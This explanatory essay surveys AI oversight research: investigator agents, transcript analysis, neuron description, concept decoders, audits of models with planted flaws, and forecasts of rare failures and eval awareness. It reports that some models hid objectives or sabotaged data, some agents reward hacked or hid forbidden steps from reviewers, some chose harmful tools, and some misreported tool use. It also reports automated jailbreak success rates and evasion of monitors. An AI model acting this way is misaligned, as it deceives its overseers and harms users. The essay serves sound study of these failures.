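Engels and colleagues treated an overseer's skill as rising with its general ability. Jacob Steinhardt, co-founder of Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, argued in 2026 that developers can partly separate the two. With enough training in examining AI systems, a model could become better than people at that task while remaining ordinary at most others.

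People still do most oversight themselves, sometimes with help from an off-the-shelf chatbot. Steinhardt expects this help to come too late, because a general chatbot will surpass people at oversight only when general AI surpasses people, and by then the systems that need overseeing will be just as strong. A model's abilities are also uneven, so it may be better at doing some tasks than at helping a person check them.

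The proposed solution is to train oversight agents on the large amounts of data that AI systems produce. Models have improved fastest where training data is plentiful, as in programming and mathematics. One collection of agent records can hold 400 million tokens, and anyone can record the activity of the 2.3 million neurons (single units of the network) in the open model Llama 3.1 70B.

Training also needs a way to score the overseer's attempts, and Steinhardt relies on failures being easier to check than to find. Finding a request that leads a coding assistant to insert malware into a user's program may take a very long search, but once someone has the request and the program, confirming the malware is comparatively simple. A second model can often do it, and its verdict can then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. If the argument is right, an organisation doesn't need a frontier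 model to build a strong overseer, and groups with no commercial stake in the system could examine it.

Steinhardt sorts the work by three questions and three sources of data.

| Source | What happened? | What could have happened? | Why did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Find the runs in which an agent cheated | Search for prompts that draw out harmful advice | Change part of a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes |
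| Internal representations | Describe what a neuron responds to | Search for inputs that activate a given feature | Trace an answer to the concepts active inside the model |
| Training data | Find the examples that concern biosecurity | Search for fine-tuning data that would produce a behaviour | Trace a behaviour to the examples that taught it |

Some of these questions have answers that are easier to check than others. When the question is what could have happened, a judge only has to confirm that the failure occurred. When the question is why something happened, the overseer can alter the supposed cause, see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and run experiments that separate rival explanations. A summary of what happened is harder to check, because it can be accurate and still omit the important part. Steinhardt suggests comparing summaries in pairs, reasoning that a fuller one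 would alert a person to what the other left out. But this relies on human preferences again, and it works only if somebody produces the fuller summary.

### Training a model to search for failures

The asymmetry is easiest to see in the training of an investigator agent. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write a single prompt that makes a target model behave in a specified way. The target and most of the investigators were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The specified behaviour was either an exact piece of text or a rubric, for example whether a response supports the myth that the colour red angers bulls. Training had four steps:

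1. Collect a large number of ordinary prompts and record the target's response to each.
2. Fine-tune the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it reads a response and predicts the prompt.
3. Give the investigator a response to aim for, let it propose several prompts, and measure how probable each one makes that response. Train it to favor the better prompt in each pair, then repeat with new proposals.
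4. Train further investigators with a penalty on prompts that the earlier ones would have written.

Steps 1 and 2 rely on the fact that running a model on a prompt is easy, while working backwards from a response to a prompt is hard. The easy direction supplies training examples for the hard one. Step 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. When the goal is an exact text, the target model's probabilities provide the score.

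Another model acts as the judge, estimating how well a response fits the rubric. Li and colleagues trained one model to write responses that the judge would accept and another to find prompts that produce those responses. In an early trial, using the judge's score to search for prompts directly did no better than stopping after step 2.

Step 4 exists because the investigator otherwise settles on one trick, typically an instruction to repeat the desired text. In each new round the reward becomes

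reward = log P(response | prompt) − λ × log P(prompt | earlier investigators)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take λ = 0.1. A familiar prompt gives the desired response a log-probability of −1, and the earlier investigators would have written that prompt with a log-probability of −20, so its reward is −1 + 2 = 1. An unfamiliar prompt elicits the response less reliably, at −3, but the earlier investigators would almost never have written it (−60), so its reward is −3 + 6 = 3 and it wins. The final investigator mixes the models from all rounds. Li and colleagues show that the procedure is a form of Frank-Wolfe optimisation, a method from 1956. On ordinary web text, the first round of DPO cut the variety of prompts, measured as entropy, from 0.90 to 0.40, and the four rounds together raised it to 1.43.

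The table gives success rates against the 8-billion-parameter target, with 25 prompts per behaviour.

| Behaviour sought | After step 2 | After step 3 | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an exact harmful sentence | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 42% | 98–100% | 98% |
| Supporting a common misconception | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Showing signs of a mental disorder | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

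Reinforcement learning greatly helped investigators elicit behaviour that the target normally refuses, but helped very little with other behaviour. An investigator with 1 billion parameters got a target eight times as large to comply with 84% of the harmful requests, which fits Steinhardt's claim that a specialist can be small.

Prompts developed against the small Llama transferred unevenly to other models. They succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with Llama 3.3 70B, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Li and colleagues replaced the real user conversations in step 1 with synthetic ones, the rate fell to zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to 8% or less for GPT-4o. Real conversations may include jailbreaks, which are prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safety training. The investigator's ability to attack other companies' models may therefore have come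 partly from human attackers.

The open-ended results also depend on a lenient judge. One published success concerns the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person vampire story, the target continued it, and the judge counted the result as a hallucination, although a reader would call it fiction. Li and colleagues report some reward hacking of their judges. For harmful requests, they added a check that the response was harmful, and they acknowledge that the standard grader still accepts some false positives. Estimating how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour requires a further method, the propensity bound.

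### Turning a vague concern into a rubric

Li's investigators started from a behaviour that somebody had already described. Someone responsible for a working agent often starts instead with a suspicion and many trajectories, the full records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. A single trajectory can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system for reading collections of trajectories, meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, broken tasks and faults in the software around the agent.

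In Docent's original workflow, a user types a loose description of a behaviour, such as an agent repeatedly calling a missing program. Transluce explains that a refinement agent then samples trajectories and proposes a first rubric. The user makes the rubric more precise by looking at examples and answering follow-up questions. A judge model then applies the finished rubric to the whole collection.

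The refinement is necessary because, as Transluce points out, people recognise cheating or sycophancy more easily than they can define it, while judge models apply a rubric literally. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce adds, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, that people disagree about what sycophancy is. Someone searching for it has to decide, for instance, whether sincere praise for a good idea counts. A rubric records that decision so that others can dispute it, but even a carefully worded rubric can miss a form of the behaviour that was absent from the sampled trajectories.

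Transluce no longer recommends rubric refinement as the main way to use Docent. In its newer workflow, called an analysis plan, database queries filter and group the trajectories before a language model reads the selected ones. The queries are fast and give the same result every time, so less of the analysis depends on the less predictable model. The user can edit each step of the plan.

Public bodies use similar tools. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its open-source tool in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it uses AI to find cheating in its tests of agents. An agent that cheats on a test gets credit for a skill it may not have, so finding the cheating helps keep the results accurate. These tools usually analyse transcripts after a run is over,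 whereas monitors of live agents have to decide while there is still time to act.

### Describing neurons

Steinhardt's main evidence that a specialist can beat a larger general model comes from work on describing neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted a short description of what makes each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B active. For each neuron, they collected the passages on which it was most active and had GPT-4o-mini write up to 50 candidate descriptions. They then needed a way to choose among the candidates.

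For this they trained a simulator, a model that reads a description and predicts the neuron's activity on each token of new text. A description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For one neuron, "mentions of stability, reliability" and similar wording scored 0.08, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A person could easily have believed either description. The test passages include random text as well as passages that strongly activate the neuron, so overly broad descriptions score lower.

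Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions and had it describe all 458,752 neurons they were studying, at about 4.6 cents each. On 100 random neurons, its descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert, who was one of the researchers and could see the scores while revising. With a simulator that had not trained on similar descriptions, the model's lead was smaller, at 0.38 to 0.34. The expert spent 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing the full set by hand would take about 27,500 hours.

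The team then trained an explainer with 8 billion parameters on descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, and it scored slightly higher than that model. Choi and colleagues report a comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4, although Steinhardt describes the result as a small model beating GPT-4. The result still supports the idea that checked data can improve an overseer, but the method depends more on general ability than Steinhardt suggests, because a general model wrote the candidate descriptions and the scoring only selected among them.

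Even high-scoring descriptions mostly cover a neuron's strongest activity and may not fit its weaker activity. They identify what the neuron responds to but don't explain how the model uses it.

### Answering questions from a model's internal states

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes two components trained together to explain a model's behaviour. An encoder reads the activations (internal numerical states) of Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. It learns a dictionary of 32,768 concepts during training and passes on only the 16 most active for each token. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trainable add-on, receives those concepts and a question in plain English. Because the encoder does not receive the question, it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions. The concepts are the decoder's only information about the activations, so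 a person can inspect all of that information.

The decoder first learns by predicting text, which requires no human labelling. The researchers cut web passages into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the middle piece into concepts, and the decoder uses those concepts to predict the last piece. The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder on questions about Llama's assumptions about its user, such as marital status. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped activating until the researchers added a training term that revived them.

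They tested the system on cases where a model's own account is unreliable:

- **Jailbreaks.** The decoder read Llama's activations on 50 harmful requests in each of three disguises, before any response. When the disguise was a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful purpose about half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On a more complicated disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled its success, so the limit was discarding information that mattered.
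- **Hidden hints.** Llama received the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it tended to invent a clever method. The decoder exposed the hint far more often. It did best without the limit, and an older method that reads all the activations came a close second.
- **Injected concepts.** The researchers artificially added one of 58 concepts to Llama's activations. The decoder named the right concept much more often than Llama did, although it had never trained on altered activations.

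The explanations are harder to verify. When Llama refuses a dangerous request, it usually cites the user's safety. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept whose description includes legal contexts was strongly active, but this is weak confirmation because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events. The decoder's explanation of why Llama calls 9.11 larger than 9.9 is better supported. It mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, date concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

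More training data improved the decoder on most tests, but the interpretability of its concepts levelled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders, an established method that learns concepts by reconstructing activations, overtook the decoder with more data when allowed 50 active concepts. They were also better at listing concepts relevant to the injected ones. Someone who wants to browse a dictionary of concepts may therefore still prefer sparse autoencoders, and use a decoder to answer questions.

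*Activation Oracles* reports that models trained to answer questions about activations uncovered misaligned goals in fine-tuned models, although they weren't trained for that task. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests the hypothesis that a model can learn to explain its own internals more accurately than another model can. If so, the best explainer of a frontier model would be a copy of it, which would be a reason not to rely on small independent specialists.

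### Tests on models with planted flaws

When an overseer finds no flaw in a model, the model may be sound or the overseer may have missed something. Researchers can tell which if they plant a flaw themselves. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of them found it. Unlike people, an AI agent can repeat the exercise without remembering the answer.

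Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports on three agents built for this work:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the human exercise | 13% of runs; 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a named behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
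| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for any concerning behaviour | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

Pooling findings from several investigations helped so much because a single investigator tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. The investigator's score may overstate its ability, because Anthropic also used the same exercise while developing the agent. The red-teaming agent searched broadly and returned many suspicious conversations, which a person had to read. Anthropic used this agent to examine Claude Opus 4 before release.

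Testing tools on a single planted objective reveals little about which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and tools but no special training. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

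| Tools added to ordinary chat | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing auditing agent | 30.9% |
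| Altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Making the target write the user's next message worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions trained less stringently to conceal it.

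The helper mattered because the investigator used tools poorly on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could supply the target's first words, it often chose words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Some tools made the investigation worse by distracting the investigator from better leads. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. The altered targets in the honesty condition often claimed to have faults they didn't have.

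How the researchers trained the flaw into a model mattered as much as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with ordinary ones. Before any training in concealment, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on demonstrations in about 9%. The researchers then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. One only showed the model evasive answers to copy. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

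Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and copied evasive answers, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and undergone KTO. The second group was the hardest to investigate. On those models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

These differences help explain an apparent conflict over interpretability tools. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the tools were key to finding the hidden objective, along with a search of the training data. In AuditBench, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets and slightly lowered it on models with KTO training. The researchers had also trained the 2025 model on documents, so its internals may have been unusually easy to interpret. A flaw that arises in ordinary training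 could be even harder to detect with these tools, since fine-tuning a narrow behaviour into a model tends to leave a small, readable trace.

In a 2026 blind test that came closer to real conditions, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes to code. The models misbehaved mainly when used inside Anthropic. A human-led audit caught all three, but the automated agent working alone found only one, even though Anthropic had not trained the models to avoid detection.

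### Where checking stops being easy

Readers of Steinhardt's essay questioned the asymmetry the argument depends on. A reward hack may be subtle enough to fool expert programmers, and a model may hold back on safety research in a way that looks like a lack of ability. If the judge can't recognise the failure either, there is no reward to train an overseer on. Steinhardt replied that such behaviours should break down into simpler concepts that someone can check, and that a good enough interpretability assistant could understand the concepts and how they fit together.

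This is close to the hope behind debate and amplification, and the difficulty is again in combining the pieces. In AuditBench, one target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder pointed the investigator to directly relevant features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. It also mistook a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic for a sycophant, although the summaries it was given described the pattern. Steinhardt's remedy could still work, since this investigator was untrained, but the investigator failed at the step the reply assumes will work.

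An overseer can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. One reader asked whether the neuron explainer was just writing descriptions that suited another model. Steinhardt answered that its score depends on how well its descriptions predict real neuron activity, but conceded that some of them probably suited the simulator better than a human reader. Manual spot checks suggested that higher-scoring descriptions were better. Scoring by prediction requires something objective to predict, so this defence doesn't extend to a rubric about harm or sycophancy.

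Agents can also cheat on objective scores, as some did in the automated weak-to-strong research. In Anthropic's follow-up with Claude Sonnet 5, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

The model under examination may also learn to beat the overseer. A reader thought it unwise to train a model directly against a decoder's concepts, but thought it might be safe to train on an investigator's discoveries or to repair faulty training tasks that Docent exposes. Steinhardt largely agreed, and questioned whether RLHF-style training is the right way to align models in the long run. If developers could trace a behaviour to the training data that caused it, they could remove that data. How far they can train a model against an overseer before the overseer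 stops working is partly an experimental question.

The same reader objected that the essay assumed the subject isn't working against its overseers. Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a subject that was. Overseers can also be much smaller than frontier models, which Steinhardt thinks makes them less likely to develop strange tendencies of their own. The point about size fits Li's investigators better than Predictive Concept Decoders, whose decoder is a copy of the model it explains. The reader replied that a subject whose general ability keeps growing might learn to deceive even an overseer that grades work better than any person. Using the overseer only for audits, and not in training, would give the subject fewer chances to learn this, but would lose much of the overseer's value. The tests with planted flaws cannot settle the disagreement, because their targets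 had at most learned to withhold a confession, which is much simpler than working out what an investigator will look for and misleading it.

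## How can a model's closeness to failure be measured before it is used?

Sarah Schwettmann argued in the 2025 talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that, besides looking for a model's flaws, a developer needs to know how close the model is to failure before releasing it. Developers would need to keep measuring even a model that matched human preferences perfectly, because its behaviour also depends on how it fits into the world around it.

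Schwettmann drew on Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents. Cook's essay *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) ends with the principle that running a system without failures requires experience of failure. Operators have to recognise where the system's performance starts to break down, which Cook called the edge of the envelope, and whether their actions move the system closer to that edge. They can't learn this from a clean safety record, because a system just inside the edge can have the same record as one far from it.

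A language model's closeness to failure depends on its propensity (the probability that it misbehaves in a given situation) and on its sensitivity to small changes of input. It also depends on how common the triggering situations are, because even a low propensity does harm if they come up often enough. The expected failure rate combines propensity and use:

failures per conversation = sum over situations of (share of conversations × propensity)

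Suppose one conversation in a million uses an odd format that the model answers badly half the time. That causes 0.5 failures per million conversations. If a tenth of conversations ask for medical advice, and the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 of those, that causes one failure per million, twice as many. Yet a tester who tried each kind of prompt a hundred times would almost certainly notice only the failures with the odd format.

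### Why a clean test proves little

A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 10 million has about a 0.1% chance of failing in a test of 10,000 prompts, but it will fail about 100 times in a service that answers a billion. If a test of 10,000 random prompts finds no failures, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A rate just below that would produce nearly 300,000 failures in a billion prompts.

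*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use handle billions a day. Larger tests are expensive. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million prompts, a developer would need to test about 30 million prompts and grade the replies. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 1,000 replies, the developer would have to find about three real failures among some 30,000 false alarms.

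### Putting a floor under a rare behaviour

Running a model once on a prompt shows only whether a behaviour occurred that time. Estimating the model's propensity, the probability that it produces the behaviour, is informative even when every reply looks fine. Transluce's 2025 propensity bound is a way to do this for behaviours too rare to sample.

Write x for the prompt, y for a reply, and B for the behaviour. The model gives reply y with probability p(y|x), and P(B|x,y) is the probability that the reply counts as showing the behaviour, according to a judge model. The propensity adds up all possible replies:

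P(B|x) = Σ p(y|x) × P(B|x,y)

If the total is one in a million, replies sampled from the model will nearly all be harmless. Transluce therefore uses a separate proposal model, q, whose job is to write replies that do show the behaviour. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y|x) turns the sum into an average over the proposal model's replies:

P(B|x) = average over y drawn from q of [p(y|x) × P(B|x,y) / q(y|x)]

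This equality requires that q can produce every bad reply. If it can't, the average falls below the true propensity, which does no harm to a lower bound. The last step uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log P(B|x) ≥ average over y drawn from q of [log P(B|x,y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

Suppose the judge is certain that exactly two replies are bad, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.0006 and 0.0004, so the true propensity is 0.001. A proposal model that always writes the more probable reply gives a bound of 0.0006, because it misses the other one. One that writes each reply half the time gives a bound of about 0.00098. One that writes them 60% and 40% of the time, in the same proportion as the model, gives a bound equal to the true value, because the ratio of p to q is 0.001 for both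 replies.

The method requires the probability that the model would have produced a particular reply that someone else wrote. Anyone can compute this for an open-weight model, but many commercial services don't reveal it.

Schwettmann explains that the bound solved the problem of sparse rewards in training investigator agents to find very rare behaviours. If one prompt has a propensity of one in 10 million and another has one in 100,000, a thousand samples from each will probably contain no bad reply, so an investigator can't tell that the second prompt is a hundred times more likely to produce one. With a good proposal model, the bound would be about −16.1 for the first prompt and −11.5 for the second (in natural logarithms), and training can use that difference to favour the second.

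According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the organisation, the agents searched for realistic prompts to use against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found concerning behaviours that nobody had known about, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In the case Schwettmann describes, the investigator wrote as a distressed user asking what to do, and Qwen suggested an act of self-injury. No one would have thought to test for that reply, and the prompt contained no jailbreak trick. The finding doesn't establish how many real users would write something similar.

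A small lower bound also cannot certify that a model is safe. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how well the proposal model imitates the model's own bad replies, which nobody knows in advance. A bound of one in a billion may come from a safe model or from a proposal model that generated the wrong kind of reply. Certification would require an upper bound, which has to account for all the bad replies that were never proposed. Even a tight bound covers only one prompt at a time and is affected by the judge's mistakes.

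### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues use a sample of prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce a given behaviour. Most tests would count a jailbreak that works once in 100 attempts as a failed attack, but this method gives it a value of 0.01. They base their forecast on values like this.

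The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study floods and other record events. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest a developer should expect among n prompts. The theory suggests that for large n, −log Q(n) often shrinks as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor.

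Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10⁻³). With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, which is multiplication by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent should be 2.25 at 10,000 prompts, a success rate of one in 178, and about 1.69 at 100,000 prompts, or one in 49. Jones and colleagues make this extrapolation by fitting a straight line to the ten highest success rates in the test, after transforming each rate p to −log(−log p).

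The same curve gives an estimate of how many prompts exceed some danger level, such as a 50% success rate. It also helps estimate the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment goes wrong. This chance can be high even if no prompt exceeds the danger level. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, there will be at least one failure 63% of the time.

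To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000.

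The extreme-value method's average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Some of the misses must have been very large, though mostly in cases where both the predicted and actual probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the errors that would lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

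Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate that in a single pass. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies to each prompt and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. This test is more realistic, but 1,000 prompts require at least 100,000 replies.

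The researchers also tested the method without an attacker. Claude wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and a model working under each set answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. It was off by 0.14 on the questions that matter, where no instructions in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it does with real tools.

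The method assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt to the model they are attacking, and people find new uses for a more capable one. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of prompts relies on the line staying straight well past the range anyone has checked.

### Changing one feature at a time

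Researchers can vary one feature of a situation and hold the rest fixed to see how small a change would trigger a failure. Schwettmann described preliminary work of this kind at Transluce, where researchers took inputs that investigator agents had found and varied their features to see how each affected the model's reply.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons across 979 scenarios, using six kinds of pressure. In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that would complete it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while messages raise the pressure, for example with a deadline or a shortage of money.

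Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases under pressure. Across the six kinds of pressure, its rate varied only between 74% and 82%, and that of OpenAI's o3 between 8.5% and 12.6%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the kind of pressure. Giving the harmful tool a name that didn't sound dangerous raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's description and the warning about consequences stayed the same. Testing only the alarming name would have made o4-mini seem much further from failure than it was.

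These rates don't estimate how often the failure happens in use, because the safe tool never works and an agent that follows the rules can't finish. The comparisons between conditions are more useful, but even they can mislead if researchers start with a prompt they picked because it triggers the failure. Almost any edit to such a prompt will seem to make the model safer, because the starting point was extreme. *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, estimates how strongly each of 12 features of an agent's environment affects unsanctioned behaviour, and takes explicit precautions against this sort of circular analysis.

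### Estimating what real users will meet

None of these methods measures how often the dangerous situations arise. Where real conversations are available, Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour on them directly. Transluce is also building simulated users, models that write as a realistic user would, so that researchers can test several models in the same situations. Simulated users are good for comparing models, but researchers would first have to show that they raise the same problems as real users, and about as often, before using them to measure an absolute failure rate.

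OpenAI has the real conversations. Its method, deployment simulation, is the subject of a 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
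3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and take its rate in the sample as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

Most safety tests lack the last step. A score on a hand-written benchmark, unlike a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, doesn't predict a rate that can be checked against later results.

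Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, from forbidden sexual content to lying about the use of a tool. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the production figures, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared their forecasts with ones based on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and with the naive assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

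| Rival forecast | Simulation closer, all categories | Simulation closer, rate changed by 1.5× or more |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| No change from the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |

Overall, the simulation predicted misbehavior rates no better than assuming they would stay the same as in the previous model. Rates in many categories change little between successive models, so that assumption is hard to beat, and the simulation adds errors of its own. The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Across several releases, it was right in 12 of the 13 cases where challenging prompts were also available, while those prompts were right in 7. Developers worry most about sudden changes, so the simulation is more useful than its overall accuracy suggests.

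The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own production conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects its sampling software, which it has since changed. In a retrospective check, the method would also have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

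Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model make up the tools' responses. When that model had no other resources, the simulated runs were mistaken for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. The figure rose to 49.5% when it could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. A perfect imitation would score about the same.

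Outsiders can run a less accurate version using public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to tell a common failure from an uncommon one.

Sample size still limits which failures a simulation can find. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling when estimating the failure rate. If risky conversations were 1% of use but half the sample, each would get a fiftieth of its normal weight in that estimate. This method requires knowing beforehand which conversations are risky.

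### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. The same OpenAI study measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. One copy of the model produced the transcripts, and a separate copy judged whether each came from a test. Other monitors read the first copy's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how overseers would assess it.

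| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Suspects an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Alignment tests | about 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |

The judging copy relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A strong argument for using real conversations is that they lack these cues.

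A model's ability to recognise tests matters when it changes the model's behaviour, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on that model, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, so its good test results had depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested.

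Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite error at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they examined did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was false. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong had the largest gaps between test and real performance. For instance, an agent that takes a locked file for a test of persistence may try to get round the lock.

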